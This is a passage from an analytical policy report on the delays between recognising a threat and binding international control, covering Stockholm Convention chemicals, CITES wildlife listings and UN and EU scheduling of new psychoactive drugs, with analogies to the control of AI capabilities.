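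Seppälä's explanation gives reason to doubt the value of the long review. The committee had studied these chemicals for almost three years and had asked for information about their uses, yet some governments looked into those uses only when a ban was imminent. An earlier deadline might have produced that information, while more time in committee would not necessarily have done so. The committee's chair, Peter Dawson, saw the timing differently. He accepted that parties may ask for further exemptions, but recalled how little time the committee had had to examine every use.

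SCCPs are a similar case. After ten years of work, the committee still had not settled the main political question, whether to allow exemptions, and recommended a listing "with or without specific exemptions". The Conference then exempted nine groups of uses, including leather processing, waterproof paints, adhesives and metal processing.

Exemptions also delay a control's full effect. The decision on MCCPs allows their use in certain industrial metalworking fluids until 2036 and in spare parts for vehicles and machinery until as late as 2041. Some uses may therefore remain lawful nineteen years after the committee screened MCCPs in January 2022. C&EN's *2 plastics additives, insecticide face global ban* (2023) quotes Sara Brosché, science adviser at IPEN, a network of environmental groups, who blamed financial interests for exemptions in the 2023 listings that would keep exposing waste workers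 to Dechlorane Plus and UV-328. Methoxychlor, which the European Union and the United States had already banned, was listed without exemptions after much easier negotiations.

The UV-328 listing shows how hard it is to correct a listing once the Conference has adopted it. In the last week of February 2025, just before the objection period expired, Thailand, the European Union, Norway and Ethiopia refused the listing. Singapore and the United Kingdom had refused it earlier. The United Nations' *Entry into Force of Amendments to Annex A* (2025) names all six as exceptions to the listing's effective date of 26 February. Ten weeks later, the Conference reopened the entry and added an exemption for sealing tape, adhesives and coatings on aircraft, which expires by the end of 2030.

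The committee did not examine the aircraft exemption, because the Conference gave it no mandate to. That saved years of review, but the amendment still needs a notice and a year for objections. The exemption becomes available on 9 October 2026, 17 months after the vote and more than 19 months after the ban on UV-328 took effect. Correcting a listing is therefore slow, as adding one is, even when the parties agree on the correction and skip the expert review.

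Manufacturers can replace a listed chemical with a similar one that is not listed. Norway nominated the flame retardant decabromodiphenyl ethane (DBDPE) in 2026. According to the National Law Review's *Potential Listing of Flame Retardants DBDPE and TBPH in Stockholm Convention*, the nomination states that production and use of DBDPE have grown over the past decade largely because it replaced decabromodiphenyl ether, which the Conference listed in 2017. Canada and Australia have adopted or announced their own prohibitions of DBDPE, with exemptions. The committee scheduled the nomination for screening in September 2026. If it clears one stage a year from that meeting, it will reach the Conference of 2029, and a listing could bind opt-out parties in late 2030, twelve years after they became bound to stop making and using the chemical DBDPE replaced.

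## Statistical studies of wildlife trade listings under CITES

The Stockholm records begin when a committee screens a chemical, so they leave out the years when scientists knew the chemical was a problem but no government had nominated it. Researchers can measure those years for wild species because a scientific body keeps its own dated list of species in danger. Species on that list have often waited more than a decade for CITES protection, although the treaty's procedure can take as little as eight months.

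### From the Red List to an appendix

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) publishes the Red List, which grades species by their risk of extinction. Its assessors apply numerical thresholds for measures such as population size and rate of decline. A grade has no legal force under CITES, so a government still has to propose the species for listing.

Frank and Wilcove (2019), in *Long delays in banning trade in threatened species*, checked whether and when CITES had put threatened species on Appendix I or II. According to Faunalytics' summary of the study, *Threatened Species Often Wait Years For Legal Protection*, they studied 958 species that the Red List had classed as Vulnerable, Endangered or Critically Endangered between 1994 and 2013, at least partly because of international trade. If governments had acted on every assessment at the next opportunity, all 958 would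 have been on an appendix by the Conference of 2013 or 2016.

The University of Chicago's *Hundreds of species at risk due to slow policy process* reports that CITES did not protect 28% of the species studied, and that 62% had either waited up to 19 years for a listing or were still waiting after up to 24. The 62% includes the 28% without protection, so the other 34%, or about 325 species, were listed after a wait. The pattern was the same for the most threatened species.

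CITES had listed another 36% of the species before the Red List assessed them. The University of Chicago suggests that the treaty's authorities may have had information that the IUCN lacked, or that the IUCN was short of staff. Faunalytics adds that CITES often lists a whole genus or family at once, including species that nobody has yet assessed individually. The orchid entry alone covers about 28,000 species. Some of the listings may also have come first because CITES has been in force since 1975, while the study's assessments start in 1994.

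Group entries are the clearest case so far of a negative R, the recognition lag in the inequality. A species in a listed family comes under control without its own nomination, even if scientists don't assess it until much later.

### Counting the species still waiting

The average wait for a listing depends heavily on how a researcher treats censored cases, the species that were still unlisted when the data were collected. In an invented example, a researcher collects data on five species in 2020.

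| Species | Red List assessment | CITES listing | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2000 | 2004 | 4 years |
| B | 2006 | 2012 | 6 years |
| C | 2002 | 2010 | 8 years |
| D | 2000 | None by 2020 | More than 20 years |
| E | 2013 | None by 2020 | More than 7 years |

If the researcher drops D and E because they have no listing date, the average is (4 + 6 + 8) / 3, or six years. Including the time D and E have waited so far raises it to (4 + 6 + 8 + 20 + 7) / 5, or nine years. Even nine years is too low, because both species will wait longer than the table shows.

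Statisticians usually handle this with the Kaplan–Meier method, which estimates the share of species still unlisted after each length of wait. One of the five species is listed after four years, leaving 80% unlisted. One of the remaining four is listed after six years, leaving 80% × 3/4 = 60%. E drops out of the count at seven years because nobody knows what happens to it afterwards. One of the two species still being observed is listed at eight years, leaving 60% × 1/2 = 30%. The estimated median wait is therefore eight years, when the unlisted share falls below half, compared with a median of six years for the three completed cases alone.

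Censoring matters a great deal in the real data because 271 (46%) of the roughly 594 species that CITES had not listed before their assessment were still unlisted.

European Scientist's *Delays in wildlife trade bans are placing hundreds of species at risk* gives the study's average as about 12 years but does not explain how the calculation treats species that were still waiting or that CITES listed early. Faunalytics describes the typical delay for species on both lists as "several years". The two figures would be consistent if the 12 years include the time that unlisted species had already waited. The average would then be a lower bound, like the nine years in the example. If it covers only completed listings, the true average is higher still, provided that the unlisted species are actually waiting to be listed.

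### Mostly a recognition lag

The 12 years run from a scientific assessment to a listing, so they include time before nomination as well as the listing lag. ENN's *Ban on Selling Wildlife May Fuel Trade*, a 2007 Associated Press report, gives 240 to 420 days as the time CITES needs to bring in a ban. The lower figure is the sum of the treaty's two notice periods. Subtracting either figure from 12 years leaves about 11 years before a government made the proposal that succeeded. Some of that time may have been spent on earlier proposals that failed.

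The recognition lag may also be longer than eleven years, because a Red List assessment is seldom the first evidence that a species is in decline. The IUCN aims to reassess each species every four to ten years, so a species can decline for several years before its category changes.

A published assessment also doesn't oblige anyone to act. Challender, Cremona and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying species likely threatened by international trade on the IUCN Red List*, describe how proposals reach the Conference as "far from systematic". A species is more likely to be proposed if it is well known or has the support of a government or campaign group. Some campaign groups draft a proposal and then look for a country willing to submit it. Shortening the procedure after nomination would do little for a species without such a sponsor.

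Frank and Wilcove want the route from the Red List to a CITES proposal to eventually become almost automatic. The parties would still vote, but a proposal would no longer need a sponsor.

### Whether the unlisted species qualify

The long average assumes that the 271 unlisted species should have been on an appendix. In their reply, *Don’t overlook CITES criteria*, Challender, Hoffmann and colleagues objected to calling these species a "backlog". The Red List measures the risk of extinction from all causes, while CITES has separate biological and trade criteria. A species can be threatened and traded without meeting those criteria, particularly if trade contributes little to the threat. The critics had inside knowledge of both systems, as they included IUCN staff and an official of the CITES Secretariat.

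Their objection affects the statistics, because a species that doesn't qualify isn't waiting for a listing and so isn't a censored case. If species D in the example never met the CITES criteria, the researcher would be right to leave it out, and the average wait so far would fall from 9 years to 6.25.

In *Criteria for CITES species protection*, Wilcove and Frank (2019) accepted that the criteria differ but stood by their recommendation, since CITES would still apply its own test to each proposal. Challender and colleagues published a further critique in 2021. In *Challender et al. (2021) misinterpret the recommendations regarding an IUCN-CITES interface*, Frank and Wilcove (2022) pointed out that the treaty reserves Appendix I for species threatened with extinction that "are or may be affected by trade". On that wording, trade need not be the main threat. They also called the CITES criteria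 opaque because the criteria mix the scientific question with the interests of the people who use the species. In *Accurate characterization of wildlife trade and policy instruments*, Challender (2022) replied that governments should list a species only where there is evidence that listing is likely to help it, and that a ban is not always the more cautious choice.

The study's data partly support each side. IUCN scores harvesting pressure on a species from 0 to 9 (highest), and CITES had listed 96% of the species that scored 9. But many Endangered and Critically Endangered species with only slightly lower scores were unlisted, and it is hard to believe that trade was a trivial threat to all of them.

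Challender and colleagues later did their own count with a stricter test of the role of trade. They started with 38,245 species that the Red List classed as threatened or Near Threatened, the category just below. They searched the assessments for signs of commercial or international use, which left 21,745. They then sorted these into species that international trade probably threatens, species that it probably doesn't, and species with too little information to tell.

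The first group contained 2,211 species at risk from trade. CITES listed 1,307 of them (59%) and omitted 904 (41%), of which 370 were Endangered or Critically Endangered. The number at risk could be as high as 8,796 if every species with too little information were also at risk. Challender and colleagues concluded that CITES does "moderately well", but that governments should still test each omitted species against the listing criteria.

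The rise from 28% unlisted to 41% does not show that CITES fell further behind, because the later count uses a different method to select species and includes Near Threatened species, which the earlier one left out. The later count also measures coverage on a single date and does not record how long any species had waited, so it cannot be used to check the 12-year average. It does show that Frank and Wilcove's loose definition of threat does not fully explain the gap, since their main critics found hundreds of overlooked species using their own method.

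Challender and colleagues also showed that a computer can do the sorting, with results comparable to a person's. A CITES document presents the method to the treaty's Standing Committee as a way to help parties identify species that are not yet regulated. This could shorten the search for candidates for listing, but a government would still have to submit each proposal.

### The 2025 conference

CITES can act quickly once it has a listing proposal. At its most recent Conference, held in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, from 24 November to 5 December 2025, delegates reviewed 50 listing proposals and added 77 species to the appendices, according to IISD's *CITES Marks 50th Anniversary, Grants Protection to 77 New Species*.

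Most of the changes took effect on 5 March 2026, 90 days after the meeting closed. A proposal filed on the last permitted day, 27 June 2025, had a listing lag of 251 days, almost the same as for the Doha conference of 2010. On 5 March, SPREP, the Pacific islands' environment organisation, confirmed that the new rules were in force. The rules included a ban on commercial trade in oceanic whitetip sharks, whale sharks and manta rays.

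The parties can also agree to wait longer. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *CITES CoP20 Amendments to Appendices I and II* (2026) gives 5 June 2027 as the effective date for four water frogs, the school shark and the golden sandfish, a sea cucumber. That is 18 months after the meeting closed, so the shortest possible listing lag for these species is about 23 months. Governments differ on which species are delayed. RVO's *CoP20 species changes* (2026), guidance from a Dutch government agency, also includes smooth-hounds and gulper sharks among the delayed listings, while the American bulletin includes them among those that took effect in March.

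American officials required the new permits from 5 March. The European Union has to amend its own species list after each Conference, and RVO expected the new version in mid-May. The regulation took effect only on 29 June, according to *Neue CITES-Handelsvorschriften ab dem 29. Juni 2026 in Kraft* (2026), a notice from the German regional authority Regierungspräsidium Darmstadt. E, the enforcement delay in the inequality, was therefore nearly four months for rules inside the EU, such as the certificates that owners of newly protected animals need. It was close to zero at the EU's outer border, because the Dutch authorities applied the international appendices to imports and exports from 5 March.

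### What traders do before a ban

CITES publishes its proposals, so traders learn of a possible ban at least eight months before it can bind them. They can use the time to buy or sell stock, just as companies might stockpile AI chips before a control takes effect. If many do so, the procedure increases the harm it is supposed to prevent, at least for a while.

In *Can bans stimulate wildlife trade?*, Rivalan, Delmas and colleagues (2007) tracked the volume of legal trade in species that CITES was moving to Appendix I, where a commercial ban applies. They found that trade tended to rise between the proposal and the ban. ENN also reports their finding that the price of rhino horn in South Korea rose by 400% in the two years after a ban, while poaching of black rhinos increased. Susan Mainka of the IUCN disputed that the delay before a ban always causes a surge in illegal trade. She gave elephants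 as an exception, because governments had made many listing proposals for them since 1989 without a similar response.

Frank (2018) challenged the main finding in a seminar abstract. After accounting for countries joining CITES at different times, he found "little evidence" that trade rose ahead of bans. He argued that earlier researchers had gone wrong by ignoring the changes in membership.

Reported trade can rise before a ban simply because another country has joined the treaty. Suppose three member countries each import 100 skins a year, and a non-member imports 60 that go unreported. If the non-member joins in the year before a ban, reported imports rise 20%, from 300 to 360, although no country has imported more skins. A researcher can avoid mistaking this for a real increase by following each country separately and counting only the years in which it was a member.

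Frank's abstract contains no figures, so it shows that the error is possible but not how much of the observed rise it explains. Later evidence contradicts his broader claim for reptiles. Mialon, Klumpp and Williams (2022), in *International trade and the survival of mammalian and reptilian species*, studied the 41 mammals and 20 reptiles that received CITES bans between 1979 and 2018. Clark (2022), in *International trade bans on endangered species tend to help mammals*, an account from Emory University, quotes Mialon as finding "large spikes" in legal trade before the reptile bans and none before the mammal bans.

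New members alone are unlikely to explain the contrast between mammals and reptiles. A country that joins CITES starts reporting its trade in both at the same time, so new members should inflate both records. They could still distort the reptile figures alone if they traded mostly in reptiles, or if reptile bans happened to coincide with waves of accession. On present evidence, a surge in trade before a ban is a real risk for reptiles, but Rivalan and colleagues' finding is not a general rule for wildlife.

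Mialon and colleagues offer practical reasons for the difference. Many of the mammals were far larger than the reptiles and so harder to ship quickly, while turtles and tortoises are easy to catch. A short warning is therefore more dangerous where traders can gather and move the goods quickly.

After the bans, mammals became up to 17% less likely on average to be classed as Endangered or worse, compared with species without a ban, while reptiles became up to 42.6% more likely. The surge in trade could explain the reptiles' decline, but the data do not prove it. The study covers only 20 banned reptiles and lacks historical data on other conservation measures that might have affected the results.

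Mialon's clearest example involves three closely related gazelles. Cuvier's gazelle and the slender-horned gazelle were Endangered when CITES banned trade in them in 2007, and both later improved to Vulnerable. The Dorcas gazelle, which received no ban, stayed at Vulnerable. Mialon suggested in 2022 that a ban might help it too. The Samarkand conference added it to Appendix II, which regulates trade without banning it, and the listing took effect four years after his suggestion.

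Rivalan wanted CITES to speed up its listings so that governments could act before a species needed a ban. Mialon advised imposing bans earlier, when a species is near threatened and the remaining animals do not yet sell for such high prices. Both proposals would reduce the incentive to trade at the last minute, but CITES cannot list species in secret because its members consult each other before they vote.

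Even an early proposal may come too late for some species. *Rarity Value and Species Extinction* describes a turtle from the Indonesian island of Roti and a gecko from south-eastern China that collectors began to seek as soon as scientists had described them, because the descriptions showed buyers what to look for. Prices reached $1,500 to $2,000 an animal, and hunters took so many of the turtles that the species is nearly extinct in the wild.

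## Surveillance records of new drugs: from first detection to international control

Illicit drug makers can get around a listing far more easily than animal traders or chemical companies can. They slightly alter a listed molecule so that the list doesn't cover it, then sell the new version until governments list that too. New drugs are the closest match for AI capabilities among the things treaties list, because both keep changing while governments decide how to respond.

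Unlike the chemical and wildlife records, drug records also include the date each substance was first detected. Laboratories and police report unfamiliar substances to early-warning systems, which log that date. Researchers can use it to measure the recognition lag directly.

### How a new drug enters the record

The European Union set up the first regional early-warning system in 1997, after the spread of ecstasy had exposed how poorly European countries detected uncontrolled drugs. *New psychoactive substances* (Evans-Brown, Gallegos and colleagues, 2022) describes the system's three steps. National networks notify a new substance to the EU's drug agency, then the European Monitoring Centre for Drugs and Drug Addiction (EMCDDA). The agency assesses the risks of the few substances that cause most concern, and the European Commission can then propose control across the EU.

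UNODC has run a global Early Warning Advisory on new psychoactive substances (NPS) since 2013. It draws on almost 500 sources and updates its database weekly, according to UNODC's *101 newly emerged NPS reported in 2024* (2025). WHO uses these records to choose which substances its expert committee will review.

The first report of a drug can come decades after its invention. Chemists at a Swiss company made nitazenes, a family of very strong synthetic opioids, in the 1950s while looking for painkillers. None became an approved medicine, and nitazenes reached the American drug market only in 2019, according to *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2025), an order from the US Drug Enforcement Administration.

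### The listings of March 2026

The three substances that the Commission on Narcotic Drugs listed in March 2026 went through the procedure together, but countries had first reported them in very different years. Two of them, N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene (isotonitazepyne) and N-desethyl etonitazene, are nitazenes. The third, MDMB-FUBINACA, is a synthetic cannabinoid that sellers spray onto herbal products or add to vaping liquids, according to WHO.

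The review and recommendation dates below come from UNODC's *World Health Organization recommends three NPS for scheduling* (2026), and the session dates come from its *Three NPS placed under international control at the 69th Session* (2026). The first-report years are those UNODC gave in June 2026.

| Step | Isotonitazepyne | N-desethyl etonitazene | MDMB-FUBINACA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 2023 | 2021 | 2015 |
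| WHO review | 20–22 October 2025 | 20–22 October 2025 | 20–22 October 2025 |
| Recommendation | 27 November 2025 | 27 November 2025 | 27 November 2025 |
| Vote (session dates) | 9–13 March 2026 | 9–13 March 2026 | 9–13 March 2026 |
| Legal effect | 29 May 2026 | 29 May 2026 | 25 November 2026 |
| From review to legal effect | 7 months | 7 months | 13 months |
| From first report to legal effect | About 3 years | About 5 years | About 11 years |

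WHO's letter of 27 November 2025 to the UN Secretary-General is the nomination. The listing lag from that date was six months for the opioids and will be twelve for the cannabinoid, which falls under the 1971 convention and its 180-day wait. Almost all the remaining time between first detection and binding control is recognition lag. For MDMB-FUBINACA, about ten of the eleven years had passed before WHO sent the letter.

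The eleven-year figure overstates the delay, because few countries encountered the drug for most of that time. According to UNODC's January 2026 count, four countries reported it in 2023 and 17 in 2024. Most of the poisonings and other toxicology cases date from 2024 and 2025. Control came between two and three years after that surge.

The date of isotonitazepyne's first detection is uncertain. In January 2026, UNODC gave 2024 as the year of the first report, then changed it to 2023 in June without explanation. CFSRE's *N-Pyrrolidino Isotonitazene* (2024), from an American forensic laboratory, attributes the first identification, in September 2024, to CanTEST, a drug-checking service. A late report about an old sample could account for the earlier year. The wait was 20 months if counted from September 2024, or between 29 and 41 months if counted from 2023.

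In 2024, an expert panelist told the Commission that getting from identifying a substance to the vote takes "several months to a year" at best, according to CND Blog. Even 20 months is longer than that, and isotonitazepyne took about 18 months using the most favourable date.

WHO could review the two opioids quickly partly because it accepted indirect evidence. Its committee had never reviewed either drug, knew of no controlled studies of dependence in animals or people, and did not know how widely people used them, according to the recommendations reprinted in FDA's *International Drug Scheduling* (2026). It relied on overdose cases, laboratory tests and the drugs' similarity to opioids already on the list. Isotonitazepyne closely resembles protonitazepyne, which the Commission had listed a year earlier, and the body produces N-desethyl etonitazene when it breaks down etonitazene, another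 listed opioid. Some members of the Stockholm committee had refused to draw that kind of inference for brominated dioxins.

The speed left little time for consultation, at least in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration published the recommendations for comment on 27 February and closed the comment period on 5 March, four days before the session opened. The government had already put both opioids under temporary domestic control on 15 October 2025, five days before WHO's experts met.

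### Whether these waits are typical

The previous year's round kept almost the same timetable. The WHO committee met on 14–18 October 2024, according to the *Critical review report N-Desethyl-isotonitazene* (WHO, 2024). The Commission voted the following March. UNODC's *CND decision on international control of four nitazenes enters into force* (2025) gives the dates of legal effect: June 2025 for four nitazenes, eight months after the review, and 6 December 2025 for hexahydrocannabinol (HHC), a semi-synthetic cannabinoid, and the muscle relaxant carisoprodol, almost fourteen months after the review.

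A disputed review can take much longer. In 2023, a government asked WHO to review coca leaf, which has been on the 1961 convention's strictest general schedule for decades. The committee did not finish its review until October 2025.

The wait from first report to international control varies far more than the time the procedure takes. Evans-Brown and colleagues give most of the dates below, but for some drugs their timeline starts later, with a risk assessment or a warning about deaths, so the true wait was longer.

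| Drug | Earliest dated European step | International control | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMMA, a stimulant often sold as ecstasy | Risk assessment, 2001 | 2016 | At least 15 years |
| BZP, a stimulant in "party pills" | Risk assessment, 2007 | 2015 | At least 8 years |
| Mephedrone, a stimulant | Notification, 2008 | 2015 | 7 years |
| AH-7921, an opioid | Warning about deaths, 2013 | 2015 | At least 2 years |
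| Isotonitazene, a nitazene | Notification, 2019 | 2021 | 2 years |

The EU assessed and controlled mephedrone in 2010, five years before the UN did. For most of that time, there was little international monitoring of such drugs. UNODC's early-warning service began only in 2013, and the EU agency strengthened its cooperation with WHO and UNODC only in 2014.

Isotonitazene appeared when all of this was in place. The EMCDDA assessed it in May 2020 (*Risk Assessment Report on isotonitazene*, 2020), and the EU controlled it the same year. WHO's committee reviewed it in October and recommended listing, which UNODC (2020) announced that December. The Commission's next main session was in 2021, and UNODC dates international controls on the recent nitazenes from that year.

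Better surveillance hasn't made every listing fast. N-desethyl etonitazene appeared in 2021, and listing it still took about five years. The shortest waits in both tables are for opioids linked to deaths. Deaths may lead WHO to give a drug priority, but eight hand-picked cases can't establish that.

A drug can also cause much of its harm before even a fast procedure finishes. In 2017, the EU agency warned about carfentanil, an extremely strong relative of fentanyl, and assessed its risks. Pathologists in England, Wales and Northern Ireland found carfentanil in 51 deaths that year, a peak that accounted for most of their detections of new opioids. The agency warned of deaths linked to acryloylfentanyl, another relative of fentanyl, in 2016 and assessed its risks in 2017.

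### Far more arrivals than listings

Countries reported 755 new psychoactive substances in 2024, 118 of them for the first time, according to UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026*. The Commission listed five new psychoactive substances in March 2025 and three in March 2026. The 2025 listings amount to about one for every 24 substances first reported in 2024.

These counts keep rising after the year ends because countries report late. In October 2025, UNODC's *Record high of 688 individual NPS reported worldwide in 2024* (2025) put the total for 2024 at 688, including 101 substances reported for the first time. Figures for a recent year are therefore too low when first published, and an apparent fall in new drugs may disappear as later reports arrive.

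In the EU's longer record, officials chose not to assess most of the new substances reported to them. Countries notified 884 substances between 1997 and 2021. The agency assessed 37 of them, the EU controlled 27, and 26 of those later came under international control.

WHO's committee rarely turns down the substances it reviews. It recommended eight of the eleven on its agenda for listing in October 2020, and all three new ones in October 2025, so the number of listings depends mainly on how many substances WHO puts on the agenda.

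Many new drugs disappear by themselves and don't need a listing, so a short agenda is not necessarily a serious failing. The average new psychoactive substance lasts less than two years in a national drug market, according to UNODC (2026). Listing all 118 newcomers would have meant examining many drugs that were about to disappear. WHO and UNODC instead try to pick the most harmful, widespread and persistent ones.

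This also biases the waiting times. A drug that vanishes after a year never gets a listing date, so the listed drugs are mostly those that lasted long enough to be listed. In the inequality, W for an average drug in one country is under two years, which is shorter than most of the waits in the two tables.

The window is probably longer worldwide, because a drug can fade in one country and then appear in another. If the market were stable, the number of substances seen in a year, N, would depend on yearly arrivals, A, and the average time in circulation, T:

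N = A × (T + 1)

The formula includes the extra year because a drug counts towards the total even if it was around for only part of the year. With the 2024 figures, T is 755/118 − 1, or about 5.4 years. The estimate is rough because arrivals vary from year to year and countries don't report every drug every year. Still, it suggests that an international listing can come too late for the country that first found a drug but in time for others.

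The counts also don't measure how many people take a drug. A country that reports one seizure counts the same as a country with thousands of users. UNODC notes that only a limited number of countries report how many samples they have tested, and a laboratory without a reference sample may miss a new substance.

### What happened after control

*Legislating novel psychoactive substances* (2026), a King's College London study, compares the dates of British, Chinese and UN controls with the drugs that pathologists found in people who died in England, Wales and Northern Ireland between 2007 and 2022. It reports that Britain usually acted first, with little visible effect, while detections tended to fall after China, a major producer, introduced its own controls. They fell most clearly after China banned whole families of synthetic cannabinoids in 2021, from 112 detections that year to 14 in 2022.

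China's ban was a national measure, so it provides little direct evidence about UN listings. AH-7921 provides some. China controlled it in 2015 because of the UN listing, and it then disappeared from the British deaths, while four fentanyl relatives that China banned on its own initiative that year kept appearing until 2021. One drug is a weak basis for a conclusion, but India's record suggests that UN listings also matter in another way. The controls on specific new drugs that the researchers examined there came at the same time as the UN listing or after it. If a producer country waits for the UN, the listing date determines how early control can begin.

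Some of the declines might have happened anyway. Detections of the stimulant 4-methylethcathinone fell sharply from 2013, although China did not control it until 2016. Because the average drug lasts less than two years in a country, many will fade soon after a ban even if the ban had no effect. The researchers ran no statistical tests, because the three sets of controls came too close together, and they do not claim to have proved cause and effect. Coroners also don't always order tests for new drugs.

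A listed drug that no longer appears in British deaths can stay on the market in other countries for years. In 2024, nine years after the UN controlled mephedrone, 40 countries reported it, more than for any other new stimulant. The synthetic cannabinoid MDMB-4en-PINACA, which WHO recommended for listing in 2020, turned up in 48 countries.

When a new drug becomes scarce, users may go back to an old one. Cocaine made up 59% of stimulant detections in the British deaths in 2014 and 86% in 2022. The King's College researchers think that Britain's 2016 ban on selling new psychoactive substances sent users back to cocaine, which may be deadlier than some of the drugs it replaced. Their explanation is plausible, but WHO has described a rapidly expanding global cocaine market, so cocaine deaths could have risen even without the ban.

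Control may also push makers towards stronger drugs. After Britain controlled ketamine in 2006, sellers marketed methoxetamine as a legal replacement, and it proved more potent and longer-lasting. At the Commission's 2024 discussion, a speaker from the International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors compliance with the drug conventions, raised the same worry about scheduling in general. An American delegate was more positive, saying that criminal activity involving a drug tends to fall after control, though perhaps partly for other reasons. The delegate asked whether scheduling now works mainly as a signal to criminals to stop using the substance.

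Nitazene makers have brought out new drugs before the UN listed earlier ones. Isotonitazepyne contains the same atoms as protonitazepyne in a slightly different arrangement. A drug-checking service had identified it by September 2024. WHO reviewed protonitazepyne in October 2024, and the Commission listed it in March 2025. According to CFSRE's *N-Pyrrolidino Ethylene Isotonitazene* (2025), an American laboratory received the next variant, ethylene isotonitazepyne, on 12 March 2025. The Commission voted on protonitazepyne that same week. By October 2025, before WHO had reviewed isotonitazepyne, CFSRE had recorded the new variant in eight drug samples.

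Each variant appeared before the UN had listed its predecessor, so the listing cannot have prompted the new variant. National controls may have prompted it, or makers may try several versions at once. In either case, a faster vote on one molecule would not have kept the next one off the market. By June 2025 UNODC had recorded 30 nitazenes, ten of which had come under international control since 2021.

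Governments can try to cover variants in advance by defining a whole chemical family. Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD) published such a definition for nitazenes in November 2024. Within a year it had to propose a wider one because the first missed ethylene isotonitazepyne and a related compound (ACMD, 2025). Both have a slightly longer link between two parts of the molecule. The new definition covers the longer link and similar variants that have yet to appear.

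Another family of opioids, the orphines, is now going through the UN procedure. Countries first reported cychlorphine and spirochlorphine in 2024. WHO's committee will review both on 19–22 October 2026, along with another nitazene and two sedatives, according to UNODC's *Five new psychoactive substances and two medicines under review* (2026). If WHO recommends listing them under the 1961 convention and the Commission keeps to its recent timetable, control would begin around June 2027, about three years after the first reports.

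## Faster procedures and what they cost

Governments can speed up a listing procedure by applying a control before experts have reviewed it, taking away a country's right to refuse it, letting it expire after a year or two, or giving the decision to fewer countries. The fastest timed cases below took six weeks to two months, and one government or a committee of fifteen decided each one. Even accelerated procedures took 14 to 20 months when a large membership had a say.

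### The EU's drug reform: no vote unless somebody objects

The European Union's old procedure for controlling a new drug took about two years and dealt with one substance at a time, according to Varì, Mannocchi and colleagues (2020), in *New Psychoactive Substances*. The Commission said in 2011 that it wanted stronger rules to replace it and proposed them in 2013, but governments argued about the legal basis until 2016. The new procedure applied from 23 November 2018.

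EMCDDA's *New legislation, bringing faster response to new drugs, applies from today* (2018) sets out the EU's deadlines for controlling a new drug. After the agency submits an initial report on the drug, the Commission has two weeks to request a risk assessment, and the agency has six weeks to deliver it. The Commission can then add the drug to the EU's list through a delegated directive, a law it adopts under powers granted by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments. Parliament and the Council have two months to object. National authorities then have six months, down from twelve, to put the drug under control. The four periods add up to just under ten months.

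Two later cases took longer, counting from the initial report, which is the nearest equivalent to a nomination. The first covers the stimulants 3-MMC and 3-CMC, and the second covers 2-MMC, NEP and 4-BMC. All five are synthetic cathinones, the chemical family that includes mephedrone.

| Step | Time allowed | 3-MMC and 3-CMC | 2-MMC, NEP and 4-BMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial report | Start of the count | 18 October 2021 | 4 April 2025 |
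| Commission requests a risk assessment | 14 days | 9 days | 11 days |
| Agency delivers the assessment | 42 days | 29 days | 42 days |
| Commission adopts the directive | No fixed limit | 113 days | 140 days |
| Parliament and Council scrutinise it, then publication | About 61 days for scrutiny | 133 days | 70 days |
| Directive enters into force | 20 days | 20 days | 20 days |
| Deadline for national law | 6 months | 184 days | 181 days |
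| Total | | 488 days (16 months) | 464 days (15 months) |

The dates for the first case come from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive* of 18 March 2022 and the version it published that July, *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2022/1326*. The dates for the second come from *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2025/2062* (2025) and a Council of the European Union document that reproduces the Commission's explanation.

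The agency and the Commission met both early deadlines. The request and the scientific assessment together took 38 days in the first case and 53 in the second, about a tenth of the total. Most of the overrun came at the next step, where the Commission must act "without undue delay" but has no fixed deadline if it decides in favour of a listing. If it decides against one, it has six weeks to explain why.

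The Commission took those 113 days to make a decision over which, by its own account, it had little discretion. In its 2022 explanation, it called the listing "a technical act" that follows from the risk assessment, and gave this as its reason for not asking the public for comments. It did consult national experts in writing for about two weeks in January.

The 133 days of scrutiny and publication in the first case look unusually long. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2022) gives dates for three earlier directives, which took between 69 and 84 days from adoption to publication. Parliament and the Council can extend their two-month scrutiny period by another two months, according to Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation. An extension would explain most of the difference, and the report, dated 1 June 2022, described the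 scrutiny as still under way. But neither version of the directive mentions an extension.

Member governments gave up the vote that the Council had to hold on each substance under the old rules. Now a listing goes through unless Parliament or the Council objects, and neither had objected to any of the first three directives. The reform also doesn't cover every EU member, because Denmark has an opt-out and none of these listings binds it.

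Even a perfect timetable would have done little to shorten the total wait. 3-MMC had been on the European market since at least 2012, nine years before its initial report, and 4-BMC since at least 2011, fourteen years before its own. WHO's experts had reviewed 3-MMC in 2016 without reaching a conclusion. By the time the EU listed it, 22 member states already controlled it under their own laws, and it had been linked to 27 deaths.

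The rise of 2-MMC may be partly a consequence of the controls on 3-MMC. The two molecules differ only in the position of one small group of atoms. Of the 2,196 cases of 2-MMC reported in the EU between 2013 and 2024, 1,902 date from 2022 or later, when governments were bringing 3-MMC under control. The Commission says that makers sell 2-MMC partly as a legal substitute for controlled stimulants, but it does not say that 2-MMC replaced 3-MMC.

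### Control before expert review

Provisional control can begin before WHO finishes its review. *Scheduling in the international drug control system* (Hallam, Bewley-Taylor and Jelsma, 2014) explains that the Commission on Narcotic Drugs can make provisional control compulsory under the 1961 UN drug convention, but under the 1971 convention each country decides whether to apply it.

No government used these powers for decades. Britain was the first, at the Commission's 2014 session, when it asked for provisional control of mephedrone, citing widespread illicit use and the success of its own ban. Because mephedrone fell under the 1971 convention, the request did not oblige any government to act. Binding international control came only through the full procedure, which ended with a listing in 2015. The emergency route did not bring binding control any sooner, although a government that wanted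 to act early could cite it.

The United States had placed the same drug under temporary control in six weeks. American law allows the Drug Enforcement Administration to do this to avoid an "imminent hazard to public safety". The agency has to give 30 days' notice, but it considers fewer factors than for a permanent listing and doesn't have to wait for the health department's full scientific evaluation. It published its notice for mephedrone and two similar stimulants, methylone and MDPV, on 8 September 2011, and the order took effect 43 days later, on 21 October. That is the shortest interval of any case here, but the order applied only in the United States.

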